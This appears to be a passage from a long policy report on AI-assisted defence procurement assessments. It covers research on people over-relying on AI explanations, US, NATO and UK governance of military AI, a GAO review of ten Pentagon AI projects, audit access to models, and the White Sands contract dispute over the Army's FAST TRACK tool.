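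The pass/fail verdict in the example is easier to correct than a kill probability, because a reviewer who rejects the wrong verdict is left with the right one. Rejecting a wrong probability still leaves the reviewer to work out a better figure.

### Experiments on explanations and reliance

The best-known experiments found something similar to the invented case. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, so that blindly following it would bring little benefit. They also paid a bonus that nobody could earn just by agreeing with the AI.

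Unaided people judged the beer reviews correctly 82% of the time, and the AI did so 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. Adding highlighted words as an explanation gave 88%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Explanations written by an expert did no better than the AI's own. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects nearly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that people could easily see the AI's mistakes on those reviews.

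Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 crowd workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, others had to think first in one of several ways, and some worked without the AI.

When the AI was wrong, people working alone picked the right ingredient to remove 49% of the time. Those who saw the suggestion and explanation immediately did so only 8% of the time, and accepted the AI's wrong choice 64% of the time. Making people think first cut this acceptance to 48%, a fairly small effect (0.36 standard deviations). No participant saw a suggestion without an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from the explanation rather than the suggestion.

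Buçinca and colleagues also asked people how much they trusted the AI. Those who reported more trust were more likely to accept its wrong ingredient choices, but not significantly more likely to accept the right ones. A high trust score could therefore be a sign that people are accepting the AI's mistakes.

Vasconcelos and colleagues showed that explanations can reduce overreliance. They had 731 people find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Half of the 340 people in the first study saw only the AI's suggested exit, while the others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. On hard mazes, which measured 50 by 50 squares, the highlighting reduced overreliance, but on easy and medium mazes it made no clear difference. In later studies, the reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow, and people accepted fewer wrong answers when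 they earned more for being right.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23. Neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference to these results.

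The outcome depended much more on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people alone identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 90%. For fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, an armour engineer is better suited to review a surrogate's prediction than an official who has never assessed a hull.

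The type of task mattered too. Combinations lost 0.27 when people chose between fixed options and gained 0.19 when they created something, although the gain was not statistically significant by itself. Drafting a finding with a language model resembles the creative tasks, while accepting or rejecting the finding is a choice. An office could therefore get good drafts from the tool and still make poor decisions about which findings to accept.

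The technology behind these results is dated. Bansal and colleagues used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and the other two experiments simulated their AI. The age of the simulated results matters less because they are mainly about people, but current models write far more fluent explanations, which might make overreliance worse. In their 2026 tests, Mayne and colleagues used current models, but they had other models, rather than people, use the explanations.

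Health care offers more recent evidence on professionals. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies published up to October 2025. Most reported benefits from combining people with AI, but these depended on whether the tool suited the task and workflow, and on training and well-calibrated trust. The studies usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. An acquisition office could make the same mistake by measuring how quickly its evaluators finish without checking how well the vehicle it bought performs.

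*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a randomised study by Guido and colleagues in which people and AI together screened cancer patients for trials. They were as accurate as a manual review of the records and took much less time. Comparing a patient's record with a trial's entry criteria is similar to comparing a proposal with a solicitation, so the result gives some reason to expect a similar time saving in source selection. It is weaker evidence for survivability judgements, where the reviewer often has no document that contains the answer.

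### Why the experiments disagree

Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in how much effort it takes to check the AI's answer. Reading an explanation of an answer to a comprehension question can take about as much effort as answering the question, so people have little reason to read it. A hard maze takes a long time to solve, but when the explanation highlights a route, people can easily see whether it goes through a wall.

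A simple calculation shows how this could work for a reviewer. If *p* is the chance that an assessment is wrong, *d* the chance that checking the explanation would reveal the error, and *L* the hours that a missed error would cost her, then checking is worth her time only if it takes less than

*p* × *d* × *L*.

With *p* at 0.2, *d* at 0.9 and *L* at 10 hours, the limit is 1.8 hours. She should check an explanation if it takes half an hour, but not if it takes two hours. If the explanation would reveal only one error in five, *d* is 0.2 and the limit drops to 24 minutes, so the half-hour check isn't worth doing.

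The mazes were unusually favourable to explanations because the highlighted route crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong. A citation to page 41 of a test report makes checking almost as easy, since opening the page takes a minute and reading the whole report could take a day. An attribution chart helps much less, because checking the prediction may still mean rerunning the simulation. If explanations reduce overreliance by making the AI's answers easier to check, citations should reduce it more than attribution charts do, though none of these experiments compared the two.

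The value of *L* also matters because people check less when they have less to gain from being right. A missed error could kill the crew but lead only to an awkward meeting for the reviewer. An office could give reviewers more reason to check by recording which of them catch errors as well as how many assessments they finish.

Some of the disagreement comes from how accurate the AI was in each experiment. If the AI is right 80% of the time, an explanation that raises acceptance of its right and wrong advice alike by ten percentage points adds eight right acceptances and two wrong ones per 100 assessments. That is a net gain of six correct decisions, even though nobody has become better at spotting the AI's errors. Bansal and colleagues found that earlier studies reporting benefits from explanations had mostly used an AI that was much more accurate than the participants. In one of these studies,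 people alone detected deceptive reviews with 51% accuracy, the AI alone with 87%, and the two together with about 75%. The explanations may have helped mainly by persuading people to accept the AI's advice more often.

Feedback may be another reason. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. Human–AI combinations tended to beat both people and AI alone when participants saw explanations and learned whether their answers were right. When participants saw explanations without this feedback, the combinations tended to do worse than the better of the two. This compares different experiments, so other differences between them could explain the result. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every question, and their participants beat both the AI and unaided people, but did just as well without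 explanations.

### Remedies for overreliance

Reviewers can judge the evidence before they see the AI's output. Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other ways of making people think first: a 30-second wait and a button that people had to press to see the suggestion. Acceptance fell from 64% to 48%, but the three methods did not differ significantly, so the drop doesn't show that judging first works best. Participants also did no better overall, finding the right ingredient 57% of the time when they had to think first and 56% when they didn't. This suggests that they rejected some right suggestions along with the wrong ones.

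Evidence from health care gives some support for independent judgement. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, a meta-analysis of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues found that clinicians did better when they weighed AI output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed work on to the other.

If an unaided assessment takes four hours, judging 100 cases before seeing the tool's output takes 400 hours, and the tool then saves no time. An office could reserve this initial judgement for findings that could change the verdict, such as the two excluded failures that decided whether the invented vehicle met its availability requirement. A 30-second wait would add only 50 minutes to 100 assessments, but 30 seconds is too short to form a view of a test report.

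People may also resist being made to think first. In the meal experiment, those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a manager who chose a design by asking evaluators which they preferred could easily pick the worst one. Making people think first helped some more than others. When the AI was wrong, it raised the share of fully correct answers, including the choice of a replacement, from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy hard thinking. Among the rest, the rise from 3% to 6% could have been chance.

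A reviewer needs only seconds to read the AI's stated uncertainty. The participants who scored 89% on the beer reviews saw a confidence figure, but Bansal and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's answer without one, so the figure may have contributed little. In the meal experiment, adding a confidence message to the explanation made no significant difference.

The main difficulty is making the confidence figure accurate. RoBERTa's confidence scores were poorly calibrated, and the researchers had to correct them with a separate set of reviews. Correcting a surrogate's figure the same way would require additional live-fire shots, which cost more than reviews. Showing a figure that is too high would encourage the overreliance it was meant to prevent.

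An explanation can also show the evidence against a finding. Bansal and colleagues tried highlighting words that supported the other answer, either in every review or only when the AI's confidence was below its median. In each set of 50 reviews, the second method showed opposing evidence on 25, including seven of the eight that the AI got wrong. People agreed with the AI less often on those 25, as the researchers had hoped, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

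That may be less of a problem in acquisition, where opposing evidence can give a reviewer something to act on. For the invented desert finding, that evidence would be the vehicle's availability of 0.78 in the rest of the trial, which is a good reason to ask for more desert hours. But someone has to find the evidence, and at an hour per finding, 100 findings would take a person 100 hours before any reviewer reads the results. A language model could draft the opposing case in minutes, but the reviewer would then have two AI-written arguments to check instead of one.

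Of the ways to make explanations useful, training people on known errors has the most promising evidence, though that evidence is indirect. The re-examined experiments suggest that people need to learn when an explanation accompanies a wrong answer, and the health-care review lists training among the conditions for success, but neither isolates the effect of a training course. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave every participant practice with an AI that made mistakes, so their experiments can't show what effect the practice had.

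In a hypothetical course, each evaluator reviews 20 old assessments for half an hour each and then learns which were wrong. This takes ten hours per person, plus the time to find 20 assessments with known correct answers. Finding them could be difficult because a wrong judgement about a vehicle may not be discovered for years. The office could instead plant errors in good assessments, such as a figure for temperate conditions in a finding about desert performance, but evaluators might then learn to find only the errors that the trainers thought of. Evaluators would also need to repeat some of the training whenever a new model made different mistakes.

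An office with little time would probably do best to combine training with independent judgement on the few findings that could change the verdict. It should still test that combination on its own staff, because none of the experiments tested the two together.

### The Pentagon's request for tests of people with AI

In March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked industry for a system that could run such tests. They named the programme MYSTIC DEPOT. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) describes two parts: benchmarks that reflect government work, and an "evaluation harness", software that runs any supplier's AI through the same tests and scores it.

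The request was for a way to compare people alone, AI alone and people with AI, including their workload and performance. According to the defence journalist Michael Peck, a question in the announcement was whether people with AI "achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". Vaccaro and colleagues used the same demanding comparison. The harness also had to find weaknesses by attacking the AI automatically, simulate poor networks and work on classified systems. ExecutiveGov adds that the benchmarks had to be hard to game and set fair baselines using open models.

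The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* describes a department that lacks standardised, enforceable benchmarks for AI safety and argues that structured assessments would support better procurement decisions.

Companies had until 24 March to respond, less than two weeks after the request appeared. The Defense Innovation Unit states that it often makes awards under this process within 60 to 90 days, which would have meant an award between late May and late June. No award seems to have been announced by early October 2026, although the unit may have chosen a supplier privately. In August, Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the department had raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them.

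The request covers AI systems in general, and the published descriptions don't mention acquisition assessments or explanations. To learn whether explanations help evaluators, the Pentagon would need to compare people who see only the AI's output with people who also see an explanation, and score their decisions on right and wrong assessments separately. In the invented example, an 80% chance of detecting the rise in correct decisions from 72% to 76% would require about 1,900 independent reviews in each group. The same chance of detecting the rise in accepted errors from 40% to 80% would require fewer than 25 reviews of wrong assessments in each group, which a small test office could manage.

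## Rules, access and staff needed to inspect an assessment

Scoring reviewers' decisions requires first knowing which assessments were right. To find out, an inspector needs a record of how the AI contributed, permission to examine the model and its data, and enough time to use both.

### What the official texts require

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. One is that AI should be "traceable", meaning that relevant staff should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and that its methods, data sources and documentation should be transparent and auditable. This principle gives outsiders no right to carry out an audit. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reports that a May 2021 memorandum added six broader tenets and that a 2022 plan turned them into 64 lines of work. NATO's members agreed on six principles in 2021, including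 "explainability and traceability". Britain's rules are in a much longer directive, UK MoD's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024).

| | Does it bind? | Does it cover AI used to assess a purchase? | What would show compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon principles and tenets | Inside the department, but as memoranda and not as a formal instruction | Probably, because they apply to AI the department uses, though they don't mention this use | Records of data sources, methods and design, and the name of the person responsible |
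| NATO principles | As a political commitment that members carry out through their own rules | Unclear, because they concern AI that members develop or consider deploying | Results of national or NATO reviews |
| JSP 936 | On all Ministry of Defence staff, though teams may adapt requirements they can't meet if they manage the extra risk | Probably, as decision support, though it doesn't name this use | Labels on AI-made documents, known errors, data origins, tests after updates and an annual assurance statement |

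In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, describes the American tenets as a memo that the department has signalled people should implement. An official who left them out of a contract would be ignoring that signal, but it would be harder to show that she had broken a rule.

In Britain, a team that used a language model to draft the desert finding would have to state in the document that AI helped produce it. The ministry exempts common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot when the resulting material is low-risk, but a finding that could decide a purchase is not. A surrogate model may also fall under the ministry's separate rules for models and simulations.

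The directive's choice between "must" and "should" affects what a reviewer can demand. Every model for real-world use must come with the information people need to understand its risks. That information should include the model's assumptions, known errors and weaknesses. Models should also give suitable explanations of their output and understandable measures of uncertainty. The ministry concedes that it may be impossible to explain an individual output in human terms, and it relies more on testing. When AI supports an important or risky decision, an expert should also check the output.

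A British team could therefore comply while using a well-tested surrogate that nobody can explain. This seems reasonable for fragments and wiring bundles, where testers can fire a thousand shots, but less so for a composite hull, where they can fire only five.

### What the January 2026 strategy changed

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy whose main theme was speed. The older principles seem to remain in place, since GAO was still tracking progress on the 2022 plan in April. But the strategy changed what "Responsible AI" means in practice. GAO reports that it now involves using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Officials must also treat objectivity as a primary criterion when buying models. Defense One (2026) quotes a passage ruling out models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful.

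Objectivity in this sense has little to do with traceability. A model with no ideological tuning could still copy the availability figure for temperate conditions into a finding about the desert, and a reviewer would need the source pages to notice the error.

The strategy also requires AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". Carahsoft's *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*, a vendor's summary, gives a deadline of 180 days, which would have been 8 July. Such a clause limits a supplier's power to restrict how the department uses a model. It might help a reviewer who wants to stress-test the model, but by itself it doesn't entitle her to see the training data or keep an old version.

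Waivers could matter more, because a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Defense Secretary Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the barriers that the department now treats as operational risks.

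The board can't waive the operational test of a major vehicle, because Congress requires it by law. The ethical principles, the tenets and the Pentagon's manual on accrediting models have less protection because they are not statutes. Since the board's job is to speed up AI, it would be more likely to waive the paperwork for a drafting tool than a test of an armoured vehicle. But if a test office bought the drafting tool without logs, reviewers would have no such logs for any vehicle the office assessed with it.

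Congress could write some of these duties into law, and the board could not then waive them. Both armed services committees' versions of the fiscal 2026 defence bill included AI governance frameworks and teams to oversee and assess models, according to INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

### GAO's review of ten military AI projects

GAO's October report is the closest public check on whether officials follow the American principles. It followed a request in a Senate report on the fiscal 2025 defence bill. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department between 12 June and 14 August 2025 and asked each about one AI project, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about the report, identifies the ten parts as the five armed services, three defence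 agencies and two commands.

The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with some independence. The department is buying or building these systems for military work, so the review's results may not apply to AI that helps officials assess a purchase.

All ten organisations had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet. Nine had set up or begun to set up oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had taken steps to establish oversight activities.

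Four respondents told GAO that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets. This is probably the most worrying answer for a future reviewer, because a contractor usually delivers what the requirements and contract specify. Three respondents didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and the other seven expected monitoring. Six offices had identified operational risks. The other four may not have reached that work yet, since some projects were at an early stage.

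GAO cautions that ten cases can't show how common these problems are. Officials had counted 378 AI projects across the department by February 2026 and thought the true number was higher. Even if GAO had chosen the ten at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a department-wide share between 12% and 74%. The survey also predates the January strategy, so it can't show the strategy's effect.

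The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The department's working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four organisations reported problems during the gap that collaboration could have eased. Twenty-nine of the 64 lines of work in the 2022 plan were still incomplete in April 2026.

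Under the 2022 plan, the services and agencies do most of the work and the central AI office provides guidance, so the team of three is not expected to inspect the 378 projects. Respondents told GAO that more access to expertise would help them apply the tenets, but a team of three can't offer much. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing needs, but had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ.

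An earlier plan to identify the department's wider AI workforce has also moved slowly. Officials intended to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 and said they needed more money. A year before that deadline, they had given GAO no further information.

The division wouldn't normally inspect an assessment of an armoured vehicle, which would be a matter for DOT&E and the services' own testers. As a hypothetical example, if each of the 173 systems that DOT&E oversaw in fiscal 2025 had ten AI-supported findings, and a thorough check of each finding took five working days, the checks would take 8,650 working days. At 200 working days a year, that would occupy about 43 people for a year, nearly all of DOT&E's roughly 45 authorised civilian and military posts. Checking only the two findings most likely to change the verdict on each system would still take about nine people, a fifth of those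 posts.

### Six things a reviewer needs

Suppose a manufacturer loses a contract and, a year later, disputes a surrogate's kill probability of 0.34. An independent reviewer would need the items below. A supplier could legally withhold some of them unless its contract gave the government access.

| What the reviewer needs | What can block it | Contract term that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier has replaced it, or treats its design as a trade secret | Advance notice of changes, and a stored copy of every version used in an assessment |
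| Input data | The supplier owns the training data, or the firing results are classified | A record of where the data came from, and inspection rights for cleared reviewers |
| Prompts or settings | The supplier keeps its own hidden instructions secret, or an update has changed them | Confidential disclosure of the settings used in each assessment |
| Output logs | The supplier has deleted them, claims ownership or can't legally store classified text | Government ownership, automatic saving and a fixed retention period |
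| Known errors | The supplier fears losing sales, or the errors would reveal a weakness | A list at delivery, and prompt notice of errors found later |
| Permission to rerun the analysis | The licence has expired or excludes outside reviewers, or no copy runs on classified computers | Audit rights that outlast the contract, and a version that runs on government computers |

Data rights are a government's permissions to use, copy and disclose a contractor's technical data and software. In American defence contracts, the government usually gets narrower rights to software that a company developed at its own expense. Officials may then be allowed to run a model but not to show its code to an outside reviewer. According to Bot Mutiny, an Air Force respondent told GAO that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

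Guidance on this has been patchy. GAO found in 2023 that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI. Airforce Technology reported that Tradewind, a Pentagon programme for buying AI, urged officials in several resources to consider intellectual property and data rights when they negotiate. Under JSP 936, British officials should consider access to data, algorithms and models when they draw up contracts, and the contracts should make clear who owns them. The UK MoD also wants contracts to address people's need to understand the AI. But a directive to officials doesn't oblige a supplier to hand anything over, so the contract itself has to contain the terms.

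If a model has been updated since an assessment, rerunning it may not show whether the original result was right. If the surrogate was version 3 when it predicted 0.34 and only version 4 remains, a new result of 0.39 could mean that the original was wrong or that the model has changed. The Pentagon's aim of adopting frontier models within 30 days of release will make this problem more common for drafting tools. If a supplier released a model every three months, a two-year test programme could use eight of them. JSP 936 requires teams to test both old and new behaviour after an update. If the team had kept version 3, running both versions on the same 50 cases would show a reviewer how much the results had changed.

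What a rerun proves also depends on the tool. A surrogate with fixed settings should return 0.34 every time, so any other number would point to a fault in the record or the software. A language model may give a different answer when rerun, so the saved record of the original run is more useful than permission to run it again.

A supplier with real trade secrets can still offer a compromise. The ministry allows for "alternative strategies" when there are good reasons to withhold full visibility. For example, the reviewer could bring her own test cases to the supplier's office and watch how the model handles them, without seeing its code. To confirm that it was the model used in the assessment, she would need a digital fingerprint of the model file made at the time, which is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file.

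Classification creates obstacles that the supplier can't remove. In Britain, a model trained on classified data must be classified at least as highly as that data, and combining many pieces of data can raise the classification. A surrogate trained on data from secret firings would therefore be secret even if its mathematics were public. The supplier's engineers might lack the clearance to investigate an error in their own product. Explanation software might also be unavailable on the classified network. A Marine Corps respondent told GAO that Responsible AI tools weren't available in its classified environment.

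### When an explanation would help an enemy

Survivability assessments pose an additional problem because the same information helps both reviewers and enemies. For the invented vehicle, the useful counterfactual explanation was that standard armour would lower the kill probability from 0.60 to 0.35. This gives a reviewer a reason to replace the thin armour, but an enemy could learn from it that vehicles with the thin kit are worth attacking with heavy fragments. A damage map showing a weak patch beside the door is more useful to both, and so more dangerous to publish.

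Removing a sensitive number may not keep it secret. Suppose the army publishes an average kill probability of 0.20 for attacks from four equally likely directions, and gives 0.10, 0.15 and 0.15 for three of them. Anyone can calculate that the fourth is 0.40 and see which side is weakest. The Pentagon gave a similar reason for taking DOT&E's reports offline. The argument has some merit, but it could justify withholding almost anything. An official who classifies a weakness should have to state what an enemy could do with the information, since otherwise she could classify a result to avoid embarrassment.

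Letting people rerun a model can also let them reconstruct it. Anyone who could submit all four combinations of fragment and armour to the invented surrogate would have the whole model. If a model had more inputs, a person could train a copy on enough queries and outputs, much as analysts train a surrogate on simulation runs. A test office should therefore log reviewers' queries and limit how many an uncleared person may make.

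A common answer is layered disclosure, in which each group receives as much information as its role and clearance allow. JSP 936 provides a basis for this by stating that explanations should suit different people's needs and that not everyone has to know every detail. DOT&E's report on the AMPV was a simple version, with a classified annex on survivability.

Cleared reviewers would receive the model, inputs, logs and explanations, and could rerun the analysis. They could confirm that the surrogate returns 0.34 and compare that figure with the firings. But they couldn't verify that intelligence analysts were right about the enemy's next shell, and they might not notice if someone had withheld a file.

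An official making the decision needs less material than the reviewers, but her summary should give the verdict, the margin of error, the conditions the evidence covers and any doubts the reviewers couldn't resolve. She has to trust the reviewers' calculations, so if the summary left out their disagreements, she would miss the main sign that something was wrong.

Bidders could see the data that officials recorded about their own product, the findings based on those data and which version of the tool was used. A manufacturer could then discover, for example, that someone had entered its composite hull as steel. Bidders couldn't check the secret assumptions about the threat, or whether the tool had treated a rival's vehicle in the same way. A cleared reviewer could check equal treatment for them by running both bids with the company names removed, but they would have to trust the reviewer's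 report of the result.

The public could learn that AI contributed, what it did, who checked it and whether live tests supported its judgement, but soldiers' families could not use this to verify that the hull protects its crew. Officials could also publish a digital fingerprint of the classified record, so that a later auditor could confirm that nobody had altered it, though not that it was correct to begin with. If the record contained only a probability, officials would have to add random characters before making the fingerprint, because an enemy could otherwise try every value from 0.00 to 1.00 until one matched.

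### Does documentation delay urgent purchases?

In a January speech quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth complained of staffing and committee cycles that take months or years, and argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". In acquisition, an extra month spent documenting a decision could lead to more deaths if troops are already driving over mines in poorly protected vehicles.

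Agreeing on access in the contract can save staff time if someone would otherwise have to reconstruct an analysis later. Suppose that negotiating access and setting up logs takes five staff-days, while reconstructing an undocumented assessment takes 60. If only staff time matters, access is worthwhile when the chance of needing the reconstruction is above 5 ÷ 60, or about one in 12. If reviewers reopen only one assessment in 20, reconstruction would take an average of three staff-days per assessment, which is less than the five needed for access and logs. This comparison assumes that reconstruction is possible, which it isn't if the supplier has deleted the model.

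There is little evidence on whether documentation saves more time than it takes. The Pentagon's 2022 plan assumes that responsible AI speeds up adoption by reducing hesitation, and the British ministry makes a similar argument about trust between allies, but neither measures the time spent on documentation or the time it later saves. The problems that officials reported while the working council wasn't meeting suggest that missing support causes difficulties, but they don't show how large the effect is. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) calls on federal agencies to collect and apply lessons from their AI purchases. Agencies could make the comparison if they also recorded the hours spent on access and on later disputes.

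For an urgent purchase, officials can also save records of the analysis immediately and write much of the explanation later. Software can store the model version, inputs, settings and outputs while the analysis runs, and a standard contract clause needs drafting only once. A full written explanation can take weeks, so much of it could follow after delivery, by a fixed date. Officials should see the list of known errors before they buy, because an official who learned that the model had not been trained on composite hulls might not buy the vehicle.

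## The White Sands contract dispute

A lawsuit over a contract at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico is the best public example of why such records matter. The Army ran an AI tool on real bids, denied that its results had played any part in the award, and later changed its account of who had seen the results.

The contract was for support services. The evaluators compared staffing plans, handover plans and prices, and did not assess whether any weapon or vehicle would survive an attack. The case shows what a court may ask about AI in source selection, but not how well AI predicts survivability.

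### A price premium of $29 million

Losing bidders can protest to GAO, and GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) describes this competition in detail. On 23 May 2025 the Army asked for bids to provide engineering support to the range's test centre for up to five and a half years. Mission capability was the most important criterion, followed by past performance and then small business participation. Together these three counted for significantly more than price.

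Three companies bid. Southwest Range Services, a joint venture, already held the contract. TRAX International Corporation, of Las Vegas, did similar work for the Army at Yuma Proving Ground. Mission capability had two parts, and the part in the first row of the table mattered significantly more than the part in the second.

| | TRAX | Southwest Range |
|---|---|---|
| Management and staffing | Outstanding (1 significant strength, 2 strengths) | Outstanding (2 significant strengths, 4 strengths) |
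| Continuity of operations | Good (2 strengths, 1 weakness) | Outstanding (3 significant strengths) |
| Past performance | Substantial confidence | Substantial confidence |
| Small business participation | Outstanding | Outstanding |
| Price | $419,992,258 | $449,372,096 |

The source selection authority chose Southwest Range because he concluded that its technical superiority was worth paying $29,379,838 (7.0%) more than TRAX's price.

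The evaluators assigned TRAX one weakness, and they did so by mistake. They criticised the company for proposing to realign the existing workforce by mirroring the range's organisational structure. TRAX replied that its proposal mentioned mirroring only once, outside the section on realignment, and that nothing in that section suggested such a plan. The Army conceded the error but called it harmless.

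GAO agreed that the error was harmless. To win a protest, a company must show that it would have had a substantial chance of the award without the error. The source selection authority had listed the weakness, but when he explained why Southwest Range was better, he cited that company's strengths and did not mention the weakness. The error also concerned the less important part of mission capability. Without the weakness, Southwest Range would still have had five significant strengths to TRAX's one, and each company would have had four ordinary strengths.

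TRAX later argued that removing the weakness could have changed the result, because the premium was $29.4 million. But a few months earlier, when the two companies' roles were reversed, GAO had accepted a slightly larger premium of about 7.6%. Bloomberg Government's *TRAX Cleared to Perform $780 Million Army Test Center Contract* (2026) reports that TRAX won that contract although Southwest Range had offered to do the work for $725 million.

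GAO also rejected TRAX's other arguments. TRAX claimed that Southwest Range would test products made by its own affiliates. An Army contracting officer had investigated this by taking sworn statements and asking the range's staff to review a list of the affiliates' products, and she found no evidence of a conflict of interest. TRAX also claimed that Southwest Range had promised to keep only 97% of the existing workforce, although the Army had credited it with 100%. GAO found from the proposal that the 97% described the start of the previous contract, in December 2019. TRAX had made a mistake similar to that of the Army's evaluators, by taking something from one part of a proposal and applying it to another.

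GAO denied the protest on 14 May 2026, in a decision that does not mention AI. Bloomberg Tax's *Southwest Range Keeps $449 Million Army Missile Testing Award* (2026) reported the decision on 20 May, the day GAO published it.

### Did AI invent the weakness?

TRAX took the dispute to the US Court of Federal Claims, a trial court for claims against the federal government. It filed the complaint in late July, according to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award*. Federal News Network reports that TRAX called the weakness "a classic AI hallucination" that nobody on the evaluation board had checked. The Army had stated that the source selection authority did not use AI to evaluate proposals, but TRAX complained that the Army "refused to say" whether the board had.

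TRAX's theory was plausible, since language models do write findings that their sources don't support. But a tired evaluator could also remember the word "mirroring" and attach it to the wrong section. Suppose a person and an AI tool were equally likely to have written the finding, but the tool made this kind of mistake three times as often. There would still be a one in four chance that a person wrote it. TRAX couldn't tell from the error alone whether the AI was responsible, so it needed to see what the AI had produced.

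The tool was FAST TRACK, which the Army's contracting staff developed. Urbaniak (2025), in *S3COE team adopts FAST TRACK tool for better source selection efficiency*, explains that it compares a solicitation with the bids and proposes strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and observations. Evaluators can check these, change them or ask the tool to expand on them. The tool then produces a write-up for the evaluation report. It went from idea to prototype in six weeks. The article, published by the Army, reports that users were enthusiastic but gives no error rate.

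The Army told the court that an analyst had been testing whether FAST TRACK could help with future source selections. According to the National Law Review, the analyst ran it on all three White Sands proposals. The government first said that the evaluation board had viewed only one of the three resulting reports and had found it "not useable". It later disclosed in supplemental declarations that the reports on TRAX and Southwest Range had gone to the contracting officer and two members of the board.

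The White Sands exercise may really have been a test, since a tool that one contracting office uses every day can be new to another. Elsewhere, the Army had already used FAST TRACK in a real competition. Urbaniak (2026), in *Strategic IT team increasing efficiency in their requirements*, quotes a director whose team changed a solicitation days before it closed so that the tool could help evaluate the bids. "We knew little about the new system," she said, but the programme was behind schedule. At White Sands, the analyst could have avoided much of the later trouble by testing the tool on bids from an old competition, or by withholding the results from anyone involved in the live competition.

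### Considering an AI report and relying on it

The court's decision became public on 22 September 2026. The court first addressed whether the AI reports belonged in the administrative record, the file of material the agency had when it made its decision. Judges review an award based on this file, so a document left out of it can't help the losing bidder. The Army argued that the reports should stay out because nobody had used them to decide anything.

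The court ordered the reports added to the record because they assessed the actual proposals, officials had looked at them, and the analyst had probably produced them during the evaluation, although the government claimed that they came afterwards. The whole evaluation board had met to view one report, and the court treated the distribution of the other two to the contracting officer and two board members as enough. The judge wrote that whether the board found the output useful "has no bearing on whether it was considered".

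An evaluator can consider an AI report without relying on it, for example by reading it and rejecting it entirely. Sending and opening a report leave traces that an outsider can check. Reliance is much harder to establish because it depends on what the evaluator was thinking, and an agency defending an award has an interest in denying it. If reliance were the test, the agency could in effect choose which evidence the court saw. Under the court's test, the Army had to produce the reports, and everyone could then compare them with the official evaluation.

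That comparison showed that several passages in the Army's evaluation of the third bidder were nearly identical, sentence for sentence, to the AI report on that bidder. The whole board had viewed that report and supposedly found it unusable.

The court thought the overlap between the AI output and the board's evaluation suggested that the output may have informed the board's work, and this was one reason it doubted the Army's account of the timing. Matching text does not by itself prove which version came first, because the tool might have repeated the board's finished evaluation if someone had given it to the tool. However, that would not fit well with an exercise meant to test whether the tool could evaluate bids. A reliable record of when each text was written would have shown which came first.

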